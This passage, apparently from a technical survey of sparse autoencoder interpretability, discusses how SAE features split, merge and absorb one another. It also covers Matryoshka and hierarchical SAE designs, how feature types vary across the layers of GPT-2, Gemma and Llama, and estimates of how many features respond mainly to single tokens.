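SAE features did best on two of the three collections. Their advantage over words may come partly from the large language model that produced the embeddings, which ordinary LDA does not use. The comparison with neural models that work with embeddings is fairer, because those models used the same embeddings.

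Joh and Yu also found that the best features for estimating topics are not the easiest to interpret. When they raised the number of active features per document from 8 to 32 in a dictionary of 2,048, the F1 score on 20 Newsgroups rose from 0.56 to 0.66, but the share of features with a reliable description fell from 35% to 14%. So a topic can be easy to recover from many features together even when few of them have a clear meaning alone.

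### Separating topics from syntax

Document embeddings avoid a difficulty that arises with single tokens, which is that a text's topic and a sentence's grammar both affect which word comes next. *Integrating Topics and Syntax* (Griffiths, Steyvers and colleagues, 2004) proposed a model that accounts for both. It combines LDA with a hidden Markov model, which moves from one word class to the next with fixed probabilities. One class is reserved for words that depend on the topic.

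For each word in a document, the model proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a topic from the document's mixture.
2. It draws a word class that depends only on the class of the previous word.
3. If this is the reserved class, it draws a word from the topic. Otherwise, it draws a word from the class, such as a preposition or a pronoun.

The syntactic part therefore determines when a topical word is due, and the choice of word depends on the topic. The researchers argue that this suits language better than treating the two influences alike, because every word has to fit its sentence but only some words reflect the topic.

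"Integrating Topics and Syntax" fitted a model that combines LDA topics with syntactic classes to about 12 million words from educational texts and the Brown corpus, a mixed collection of American English. Ordinary LDA put words such as "the", "of" and "and" at the top of most topics. The combined model moved these words into syntactic classes, leaving topics such as "blood, heart, pressure, body, lungs". It assigned only about 20% of words to topics. Its topics sorted documents into genres with 41% to 48% accuracy, compared with 51% to 54% for LDA's, but the differences are within the margin of error.

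The division between topic and syntax also depended on the collection of documents. In a set of machine learning papers, the model classed "model", "algorithm" and "network" largely as syntax, because nearly every paper used them often. A word indicates a topic only if some documents use it much more than others. SAE features probably depend on their training data in the same way, since a feature for machine learning would be of little use in a dictionary trained only on machine learning papers.

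In this model, a high-level context feature corresponds to the document's mixture of topics, which stays the same throughout, rather than to the topic drawn for a single word. This is why a feature for pets can be active on "the" even though the topic did not influence the choice of that word. A standard SAE does not build in this distinction, but Bhalla and colleagues train some features in their temporal SAEs to change slowly.

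## Token-in-context features and the effect of dictionary size

An SAE can represent the word "the" in a mathematics paper with two features, one for the token and one for mathematical text, or with a single token-in-context feature that is active only on "the" in mathematics. Bricken and colleagues found a striking number of token-in-context features in their one-layer model. In one of their larger dictionaries, over a hundred features respond mainly to "the", each in a different context.

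### Features as predictions

A feature for "the" in mathematics already appears in the smallest dictionary, which has 512 features. It raises the logits of nouns such as "denominator" and adjectives such as "latter". It is most active on "the" but also active on words such as "this" and "special" when a noun phrase follows.

That list is easier to understand as a prediction that a mathematical noun phrase comes next than as a description of the current token. Bricken and colleagues argue that every feature in their model can be interpreted both as a response to the input and as an action on the output. The second interpretation works especially well in a one-layer model, where only a rescaling step comes between the MLP's output and the logits.

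The prediction view also explains why the model would distinguish so many kinds of "the". The word means little by itself, but the nouns likely to follow it vary with the subject. In the dictionary of 16,384 features, the "the" feature for machine learning predicts words like "dataset" and "classifier". The one for abstract algebra and topology predicts "quotient" and "subgroup", and the one for gravitation and field theory predicts "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

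### How features split as the dictionary grows

Feature splitting means that several narrower features in a larger dictionary take the place of one feature in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues followed this for base64 text:

| Dictionary size | Features for base64 |
|---|---|
| 512 | One, apparently active on every token of such text |
| 4,096 | Three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, one for base64 that encodes ASCII text |
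| 16,384 | Many more |

The three features together cover roughly the same tokens as the original one. The letter and digit features predict nearly the same tokens, except that the digit feature predicts other digits much less strongly. The researchers attribute this to the tokenizer, which would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a single digit is probably not another digit.

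The third feature was puzzling at first. One token it responds to strongly is "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Decoding the top examples of all three features showed that only the third feature's examples contained stretches of ASCII, the standard code for plain English characters. Nobody had looked for this distinction beforehand, so it is a good example of a split that reflects something real in the text.

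Single-token features split too. In small dictionaries, some features are active on every "P" at the start of a word, which is odd because a model can learn what usually follows a token without using its MLP. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many "P" features for different contexts, each with its own predictions. They conclude that the small dictionary had too few features to represent these contexts separately. The share of token features in a dictionary therefore depends partly on its size, although some appear even in a model with shuffled weights.

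Increasing dictionary size does not always make features more specific to context. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "bank" in both finance and geography. It may split into separate features for "investment bank" and "river bank", but a larger dictionary may also end up with features that respond to the token "bank" in any context.

Bricken and colleagues traced features for mathematics and physics through three dictionary sizes and found that features at one size could both split and merge to form those at the next, so the splits don't form a tree. Token-in-context features should behave this way, since "the" in topology text is a special case of both "the" and topology text.

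### Two calculations

Suppose a model distinguishes 100 tokens and 50 contexts. A dictionary with one feature per token and one per context needs $100 + 50 = 150$ directions, while one with a feature for every combination needs $100 \times 50 = 5{,}000$. With Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the same 50 contexts would give about 12.8 million combinations.

Separate features use the dictionary far more economically, but the training loss doesn't charge for dictionary entries. It charges for activations. Let $d_1$ be the direction for "the" and $d_2$ the direction for mathematical text, both of length one and at right angles, and suppose that both are present with strength 1:

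$$x = d_1 + d_2.$$

With separate features, both activations are 1 and the L1 penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$. A merged feature must also have a direction of length one, so its direction is $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$. It reconstructs $x$ exactly with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which is also its L1 penalty, so the penalty favours merging. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but its training similarly favours merging because the merged feature takes up one of the $k$ places instead of two.

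The merged feature uses up a dictionary entry that could have represented something else. With $\lambda = 0.1$, merging reduces the loss by $0.1 \times 0.59$, or about 0.06, each time the pair occurs. A new feature for a missing concept of strength 1 would remove an error of 1 and add a penalty of 0.1, reducing the loss by 0.9 each time the concept occurs. Ignoring shrinkage, the merged feature is the better use of the entry only if the pair is more than about 15 times as common as the missing concept. "The" in mathematics could easily be that common, unlike a rare word in the same context. This may help explain why "the" has so many features.

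### Are split features the model's own units?

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features that an SAE would find if its dictionary were unlimited. Many of these "true features" would form groups with similar directions because they have similar effects on the output. A small dictionary would represent each group with one feature, while the features in a larger one would be closer to the model's own units.

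In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) argues the opposite, that the model has separate directions for "the", mathematical prose, topology and so on. On this account, the SAE learns common combinations of these because they lower the sparsity penalty, and a larger dictionary has room for more specific ones. Combined features that all contain "the" would also have similar directions, so the similarity that Bricken and colleagues observed fits both explanations. Till adds that common combinations may displace rarer concepts from the dictionary.

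An experiment with known features shows that the penalty can have this effect. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) built data from two pairs of features. Every example contained one feature from each pair, like a colour and a shape. They varied the penalty and the learning rate a hundredfold, and the SAEs almost always learned the combinations. When 75% of the examples contained only one feature, more SAEs found the true features, but many still did not.

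This setup unusually favors merging, because two sets of two features give four features and four combinations, so merging requires no extra dictionary entries. With $N$ features in each set, there are $2N$ features but $N^2$ combinations, and each combination is rarer. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features when $N$ is large. Their experiment therefore shows that merging can happen, but provides little evidence about how often it happens in language models.

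Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for both effects in GPT-2 Small by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. Some improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made it worse because they duplicated what the smaller dictionary already represented. Features of the first type mostly had a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary. By that standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary were new compared with a dictionary half its size, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure".

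A "meta-SAE" tests whether features have parts. It is trained on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary instead of on a model's activations, and it rebuilds each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. A feature for Albert Einstein breaks down into science, famous people, German, space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

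These results favour Till's view for many features, but they are not conclusive. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. It would also find shared parts if Bricken and colleagues were right that related true features have similar directions. Since a meta-SAE is also trained for sparsity, the parts it finds may themselves be combinations. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise trying several sizes for a given task.

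The finer "the" features make different predictions, but this evidence is also ambiguous because separate features could produce the same result. If a "the" feature promotes nouns and a machine learning feature promotes that field's vocabulary, their effects on the logits add up and "dataset" becomes the top prediction. A combined feature would be a stronger candidate for a real unit if it promoted tokens that neither separate feature promotes.

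Features also recur in the second model that Bricken and colleagues trained, with a median correlation of 0.72 between a feature and its closest match. However, both dictionaries were trained on the same kind of text with the same penalty, so artifacts of the penalty could recur too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) report in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that SAEs tend to "over-split" what is intuitively one concept, and they reproduced this in toy models.

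Till proposed adding a penalty for feature directions that are not at right angles to each other. One reader tried a version on a one-layer model, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828. This doesn't show that the features became more accurate. Anders and colleagues tested two versions on their toy data, where they could check accuracy, and neither helped.

### Absorption

An SAE that merges two independent features still needs a separate feature for each, for the times when it occurs alone. This problem largely disappears if one feature always implies the other. The word "short" always starts with S, so the SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to its "short" feature and switch off the general feature on that word. As before, the total is 1.41 instead of 2, but the dictionary needs no extra entry.

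*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) introduced the term "feature absorption" for this effect. The general feature appears to represent "starts with S", but it does not activate where a more specific feature has taken over. In a toy model with four features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one but still learned the two independent features correctly.

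In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, one feature detected words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81 (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity). It did not activate on "short", but a feature for that specific word did. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction found by a probe, about a fifth of the general feature's similarity. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

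Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the absorbed part carried the first-letter information in this case.

Chanin and colleagues measured how common absorption is by counting words on which every feature for the first letter was inactive, the probe still identified the letter correctly, and one other feature clearly had the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average rates of up to about 0.35.

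The count is probably too low because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the general feature is only weakly active. The method also doesn't work beyond layer 17, where attention has already moved the spelling information to another token. A later benchmark, SAEBench, measures each feature's contribution to the probe directly, without ablation (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, 2025). Rates from the two methods may not be comparable.

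Splitting is less of a problem for interpretation than absorption. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for lowercase "l" and capital "L", which are easy to identify and add together. Absorption, however, leaves unexpected gaps. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the new categories is "none of the others".

These experiments concern spelling, but the same incentive should apply to context. A general feature for "the" could be inactive in mathematical text because a combined feature for "the" in mathematics is active instead. A topic feature for pets could be inactive on "dog" if the feature for "dog" already includes the pet direction. A researcher measuring how long the pet feature stays active would then see gaps at the most relevant words.

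Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when the opposite happens and one shared direction replaces several specific features, which they also call absorption. Suppose $k$ specific features are present at once, and each is the sum of a shared direction and a part of its own with length $\alpha$. If every active feature costs $\lambda$, using all the specific features costs $k\lambda$. Using only the shared direction costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

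$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. In synthetic data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings tested. If only one specific feature is present, using the shared direction doesn't reduce the sparsity penalty and still leaves an error, so it never lowers the loss. This is usually the case for "the", since a given occurrence may be in mathematics or in a recipe but is rarely in both. In a large enough dictionary, sparsity alone therefore doesn't favor keeping a general "the" feature.

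Sparsity matters, but choosing a different sparsity doesn't solve the problem. In the SAEs for Gemma, dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have first-letter features with high precision and low sensitivity, and those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an SAE learns incorrect features if its L0 is wrong, and that the L0 of most SAEs in use is too low.

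### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss so that general features remain useful on their own. They named the method after Russian nesting dolls. The dictionary contains several smaller dictionaries, each made up of its first $m$ features, and every one of them has to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest:

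$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, and $M$ is the set of sizes. The full loss also has a term that prevents dead features.

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose that the smallest dictionary has a "starts with S" feature and a larger one has a "short" feature. At the word "short", the activation is the sum of the two features' directions. If the "starts with S" feature is active, the smallest dictionary has an error of 1, because only the "short" part is missing. If it is inactive, the error is 2. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ at both sizes, turning the feature off would save only about 0.16 in penalties, much less than the added error of 1.

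In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own features. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features learned specific features for both names but also kept a general feature that responded to them.

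The Matryoshka SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B have 65,536 features, with nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The table compares them with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduced absorption with a small loss in reconstruction. Their automatic interpretability scores were about the same as BatchTopK's, and training took about 50% longer. As the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, Matryoshka SAEs stayed level or improved on nearly every measure, while other designs often got worse.

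The first-letter test is narrow and doesn't involve context. The most relevant result for topic features comes from 35 classification tasks on subjects such as news, code, language and sentiment. For each task, the researchers averaged every feature's activation over a whole text and used the best single feature to classify the text. Matryoshka SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level, which suggests that they more often have one feature for a property of the whole text. But the average doesn't show whether that feature stays active throughout the text or only on a few informative words.

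*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested loss keeps early features general but doesn't guarantee that the same ones appear in each training run or at each sparsity level. *C²R* attributes splitting and absorption to losses that measure sparsity one example at a time, so it adds a term that rewards consistency across examples. It reports less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction quality.

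### Hierarchical SAEs

Matryoshka training encourages a hierarchy but doesn't record which specific feature belongs to which general one. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds that relationship into the SAE. Each general feature has its own small SAE, which runs only when the general feature is active and adds at most one specific feature. The SAE thus represents a corgi as the general "dog" direction plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

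They trained these SAEs on one billion activations from a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. The SAEs reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE with as many features as they had general features. Some improvement is expected because each general feature comes with 16 or 64 specific ones. Absorption of first-letter features was also lower and rose more slowly as the dictionary grew.

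A test with translated text is more relevant to context features. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active general features at the last token. In the hierarchical SAE, the English and French versions shared 3.8 of the eight on average, compared with 3.1 in a standard SAE, and the other five language pairs improved by similar amounts. The hierarchical SAE therefore duplicates features across languages somewhat less, but more than half of the top features for English and French still differ.

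Some learned groups bring together related features that a flat dictionary would list separately. One general feature for question words has specific features for "What", "Where" and "Who". Another general feature, for airports, has specific features that include one for American airports and one for the token "airport". Token-in-context features are harder to place because each specific feature in this design has only one parent, and a feature for "the" in mathematics could belong under either "the" or mathematics.

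## Which layers and components produce each kind of feature

The features in a dictionary also depend on where in the model its training activations come from. Kissane and colleagues used their attention SAEs to survey GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. For each head, one of the researchers read the ten features with the highest attribution to that head and looked for common themes.

### From tokens to concepts and partly back

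The features became more abstract towards the middle layers, then partly returned to syntax at the end.

| Layers | Typical features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Single tokens and two-token phrases | The top six features of head 0.1 all respond to forms of "of" |
| 4–6 | Related verbs, descriptions, induction | Head 4.5: descriptions of things as typical or extreme |
| 7–8 | Reasoning, comparisons, compound phrases | Head 7.9: "of which", "just because", "in fact" |
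| 9 | Specific concepts | Head 9.0: what is happening to time, or where focus should be |
| 10 | Physical properties, timing, counterfactuals | Head 10.5: "if", "until", "would" |
| 11 | Grammatical adjustments, two-token completions | Head 11.3, an exception, follows long-range context |

These patterns are only tendencies, so a feature's layer is weak evidence of what kind of feature it is. Head 0.9, in the first layer, already has features for long-range contexts such as headlines and sequential lists, and single-token features still appear in the later layers.

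Kissane and colleagues suspect that late layers have many rare features, such as one for each name the model might predict next, and that their SAEs failed to learn them. If so, the learned features would overstate how much of the late layers is devoted to syntax, which may account for some of the return to syntax there.

The survey also covers only ten features per head, or at most 1,440 of about 344,000 dictionary entries. Ranking by head attribution favours features that a single head writes, so it tends to miss those that several heads write together, such as the "Which" feature in the two-layer model.

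### Heads with one role or several

In 14 heads, all ten features seemed closely related. Eight heads had one or two exceptions, four had two clear groups of features, and the remaining 118 had a wider mixture. Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks.

They regard this estimate as a minimum, because a head with ten related features could still have a less prominent role that those features don't show. But the estimate could be too high if the annotator overlooked what some features had in common, or if the SAE learned misleading features. Counting the eight heads with minor exceptions as having a single role would lower it to 85%.

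The researchers checked only one head, 10.2, without using SAEs. Its two roles, copying digits (as when "Image 2/8" helps predict the "8" in "Image 5/8") and completing web addresses, seem unrelated. The team confirmed both by removing layer 10's heads one at a time on artificial texts written for each task. This is good evidence, but only for that head.

The count also depends on how broadly one defines a role. The annotator labelled head 5.10 polysemantic, although its ten context features could count as one role. Under the same narrow definition, an induction head that copies "board" in one text and "Sally" in another would have many roles.

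A single attention head may not be the right unit to study. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer model into simple pieces. They trained the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them on any text and still works when any combination of the others is removed. In the attention layers, the pieces typically span several heads. If GPT-2 Small is similar, many of its heads may seem to have unrelated roles because each contributes to several mechanisms that it shares with other heads.

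### What attention, MLPs and the residual stream contribute

Attention suits recall and topic features because a head can search the earlier text for a word and copy information from it. Kissane and colleagues knew of no induction features in SAEs trained on MLPs, and suggested that such features are unique to attention. This may be too strong, because an MLP reads the residual stream after attention has written to it, so its features could respond to the result of induction.

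MLPs are better suited to combining information that is already at one position. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) credits them with most feature extraction because they apply a nonlinear function to each token. Take a feature for "the" in mathematics. Let $t$ be 1 if the current token is "the" and $m$ be 1 if attention has brought in the information that the text is mathematical. A single neuron can then compute

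$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t + m - 1),$$

which is 1 only if both are present. Once its attention weights are fixed, a head can only add vectors, so $t$ and $m$ would each raise the feature's value separately.

This is why the attention feature that predicts "half" after a number followed by "and a" was a surprise. Attention weights may explain it, because they depend jointly on the current token and the earlier one. A head could attend to a number only when the current token is "a", which would also combine two conditions.

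An SAE trained on the residual stream, where the outputs of earlier components add up, can find token features, topic features and combinations of the two, but it doesn't show which component produced them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) suggests using these SAEs to follow how the model adds and transforms information. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained a single SAE on all layers of a model. On any one token, a feature was more likely to be active at a single layer than at several, although activity at several layers was more common in larger models.

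In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) compared the three locations in one layer of GPT-2 Small. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". In half the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in the other half it has different meanings, such as outer space and a gap between teeth. They checked whether the same feature was the most active on the word in both sentences.

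When the meanings differed, attention SAEs chose different features much more often than MLP and residual SAEs did. The researchers conclude that attention helps distinguish meanings. However, attention SAEs had a lower F1 score, which is higher when an SAE chooses the same feature for the same meaning. The researchers also point out that an SAE that activates features at random would almost always choose different ones. Part of attention's advantage may therefore come from less consistent features.

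They also found that residual-stream SAEs separated meanings better from about layer 6 onwards. This fits the survey's description of middle layers as more abstract, but reconstruction got worse with depth, which could also make features in deeper layers less consistent.

### Classifying features from weights alone

All of this evidence depends on the texts that researchers choose. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead used the weights of the SAE and the language model to classify features. They studied residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

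For a feature with encoder weights $w_i$ and direction $d_i$, they calculate two scores for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{input scores} = W_E\, w_i, \qquad \text{output scores} = W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(d_i).$$

The rows of $W_E$ are the tokens' initial vectors, so the input scores show which tokens tend to activate the feature. The output scores are its direct logit effects, with $\mathrm{norm}$ standing for the model's final rescaling step. For each set of scores, a feature counts as "semantic" if it passes three tests:

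- **Spelling:** its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings.
- **Meaning:** the model's vectors for those ten tokens point in similar directions.
- **Concentration:** among its top 100 tokens, a few have much higher scores than the rest.

One feature that passes has top tokens such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", and another has "Ex", "ex" and "EX". "Token-coherent" would describe the passing features better than "semantic", since a feature that only recognizes "of" could also pass. A feature for a broad topic could fail because words about the same topic are rarely spelled alike.

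The cut-off for each test is its median value in one reference layer, which for the output scores is two thirds of the way through the model. An average of 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B pass on the output scores. That share has little meaning by itself, because it falls from 50% with lenient cut-offs to 10% with strict ones. The pattern across layers hardly changes, so it is more reliable.

Liu and Deng checked the classification with a language model that saw only a feature's top five tokens and judged whether they had one coherent meaning. It agreed closely with the tests, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the sample included only features that had passed all three tests or failed all three, so it left out the hardest cases.

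The researchers also removed features from the model's activations while it processed text. Removing a token-coherent feature typically changed the logit of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for a comparison feature. The size of this gap is hard to interpret. The comparison features had directions of similar length, but the researchers tested each token-coherent feature where it was most active without matching the comparison feature's activity. They also measured both effects on the token-coherent feature's own top token.

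### Three patterns across depth

In both Gemma models, the share of token-coherent features is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share measured by input scores starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model, while the share measured by output scores starts near zero and climbs to over 50% in the last layer.

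Liu and Deng attribute the difference to the models' token vectors. Gemma has tied embeddings, so it uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. A direction that identifies "dog" as the current token therefore also promotes "dog" as the next one, and both sets of scores can detect it. Llama uses separate vectors, so a feature that identifies an input token need not promote any particular output token.

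The next pattern concerns attention. Liu and Deng calculated how strongly feature $i$ at one position would make a head in the next layer attend to feature $j$ at another:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key that the head computes from the two features' directions, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is their number of dimensions. They averaged the scores over all $j$ and added up the results. In Gemma, the totals are negative in early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle. In Llama, they are negative almost everywhere but largest in size in the middle. The researchers take this as a sign that features participate most in attention in the middle layers.

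This is weak evidence, because adding the same number to all of a query's scores doesn't change its attention weights. Scores of 5 and 0 give the same weights as scores of 3 and −2. The average over all $j$ is such a number, so it can peak in the middle layers without any change in where the heads attend.

Liu and Deng also applied the softmax, which avoids this problem. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, it would give more than 95% of its attention to ten features. Query specialists occur at every depth. In Gemma, their number rises and falls every two layers, in step with the model's layers alternating between attending to nearby text and to the full text. Llama, which has no such alternation, doesn't show this pattern.

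On average, 54% of features are query specialists in Gemma 2 9B but 10% in Llama. Llama's dictionary is twice as large, which may split one role among several features. The calculation also makes every feature compete with the whole dictionary, although only a few features are active at once in real text.

In Gemma and the later layers of Llama, token-coherent features usually have lower attention scores than other features. In Llama's early layers, features that recognize input tokens can have higher scores than the rest, perhaps because later processing depends on them. These are differences in averages, and the two groups overlap too much to classify a single feature by its score.

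### From GPT-2 Small to larger models

The weight-based results broadly support the GPT-2 survey. GPT-2 and Gemma both have tied embeddings, and in both, features closely linked to particular tokens were most common in the early layers and partly returned at the end. Llama also fits this pattern when its input and output scores are taken together. Differences in terminology make some of this agreement harder to see, because many features that Kissane and colleagues call syntactic would be semantic in Liu and Deng's terms.

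The agreement is weaker for the middle layers. A feature that fails the token tests may represent an abstract concept, but it may also be uninterpretable or have a purely computational role. The weights also don't show how long a feature stays active, so they can't confirm that context features are more common in the middle layers. In GPT-2 Small, the most complex features appeared in layer 9, three quarters of the way through, whereas Gemma's token-coherent features were least common around the middle.

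In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a separate check with residual-stream SAEs. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of the features that respond to one whole word are in layer 0. In Gemma, such features are spread over layers 0 to 4, so we should not expect the exact layers in the GPT-2 survey to carry over to other models.

Cho and colleagues also removed single-token features at different depths. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one from the first quarter of the layers lowered the logit of its token by an average of 0.02, compared with 0.26 in the last quarter. Removing early features disrupted later layers about seven times as much as removing late ones did. Another type of SAE for the same model showed the same contrast. Early and late token features may therefore look alike on a dashboard but have different functions, with early ones supplying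 information to later layers and late ones directly affecting the prediction.

The estimate that 90% of heads have several roles is harder to generalize than the depth pattern, because it depends on how one person grouped the features of one small model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) suggests that heads take on more functions as models grow. Testing this with SAEs would require several annotators to apply the same definition of a role to models of different sizes.

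## How many features respond mainly to single tokens

Estimates of the share of features that respond mainly to single tokens range from about 0.1% to 45% for one public set of SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. The low figure follows from counts by Cho and colleagues. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) give the high figure in *Tokenized SAEs* and argue that many features mostly reflect which tokens are common in the training text. If they are right, we can learn less from a standard SAE about how a model represents questions or topics than the size of its dictionary suggests.

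### Two ways of counting

Cho and colleagues look at a feature's 20 strongest activations and apply three conditions:

- **Gap:** the strongest activation, $v_1$, is well above the second strongest, $v_2$, so that $(v_1 - v_2)/v_1$ is at least 0.3.
- **Purity:** at least 60% of the 20 activations are on the same token, ignoring capital letters.
- **Whole word:** the token is a complete word and not a fragment.

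In GPT-2 Small, 364 of the 294,912 features pass, or 0.12%. The paper reports 1.48% because it divides the count from all 12 layers by the 24,576 features of a single layer. With looser limits and fragments allowed, 7,171 features pass, or 2.4%.

The gap condition excludes some obvious token features, such as one with an activation of 10 on every "the", which has a gap of zero. The strict count therefore underestimates the number of token features, although the features it includes are a clean sample. Other definitions are much broader. *Beyond Token Scale*, for example, also treats fixed phrases, names and markup as surface patterns.

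Dooms and Wilhelm instead gave the model each token in its vocabulary by itself, after the marker that opens a text, and recorded which features became active. In layer 8, 76% of features were active on at least one lone token. The test correctly predicted the token that activates the feature most for 39% of those features, and at least one activating token for 66%, or 30% and 50% of the whole dictionary. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of features reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common two-token sequences.

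Only a minority of layer 8 features were inactive on all of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and those seemed to have more interesting meanings. But this test probably overcounts the features that respond mainly to short sequences, because a feature can respond to a short sequence without responding only to that sequence. A topic feature for pets, for example, could well be active on "dog" alone and also stay active for the next hundred words.

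### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

Some token features could reflect a model's input text more than anything the model has learned. Researchers can check this by training an SAE on a model with random weights. Anthropic's SAE for a one-layer model with shuffled weights had many single-token features, such as ones for "span" and "file", but few others that the researchers could interpret.

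A model with random weights still produces token features because each token enters it with its own fixed vector. The random layers change that vector in a similar way each time, so the token keeps a recognizable direction.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the comparison to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made three random versions of each model. The first used the weights from before training, the second used new random weights throughout, and the third used new random weights but kept the trained token vectors. They also ran the trained models with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token.

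In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for random and trained versions overlapped, while scores for the scrambled-input control were near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, which fits the earlier Anthropic result that automatic scores separated the trained one-layer model from the random one. A random model can score high because the score only measures whether a description predicts where a feature is active, and "the word 'file'" predicts this very well for a feature that responds to that token.

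Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. Let $p_t$ be the share of a feature's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$. Their measure is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

With base-2 logarithms, a feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads its activation equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

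| Model | Entropy of its features |
|---|---|
| Trained | Rises from early to late layers |
| Random weights | Usually lower, with no similar rise |
| Trained, with a new vector for each occurrence of a token | High in every layer |

The rise in the trained models is good evidence that their later features reflect something learned, since depth alone doesn't produce it. But a feature with high entropy isn't necessarily abstract. The scrambled control has high entropy because no token has a consistent vector for a feature to respond to.

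Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced randomness into the SAE instead of the language model. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they kept each feature direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This SAE's average autointerpretation score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

The SAE could still learn a good deal under this constraint. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Freezing the directions completely lowered the variance explained by one SAE design from 85% to 58%. Like the work on Pythia, this is a stronger argument against relying on autointerpretation scores than against SAEs.

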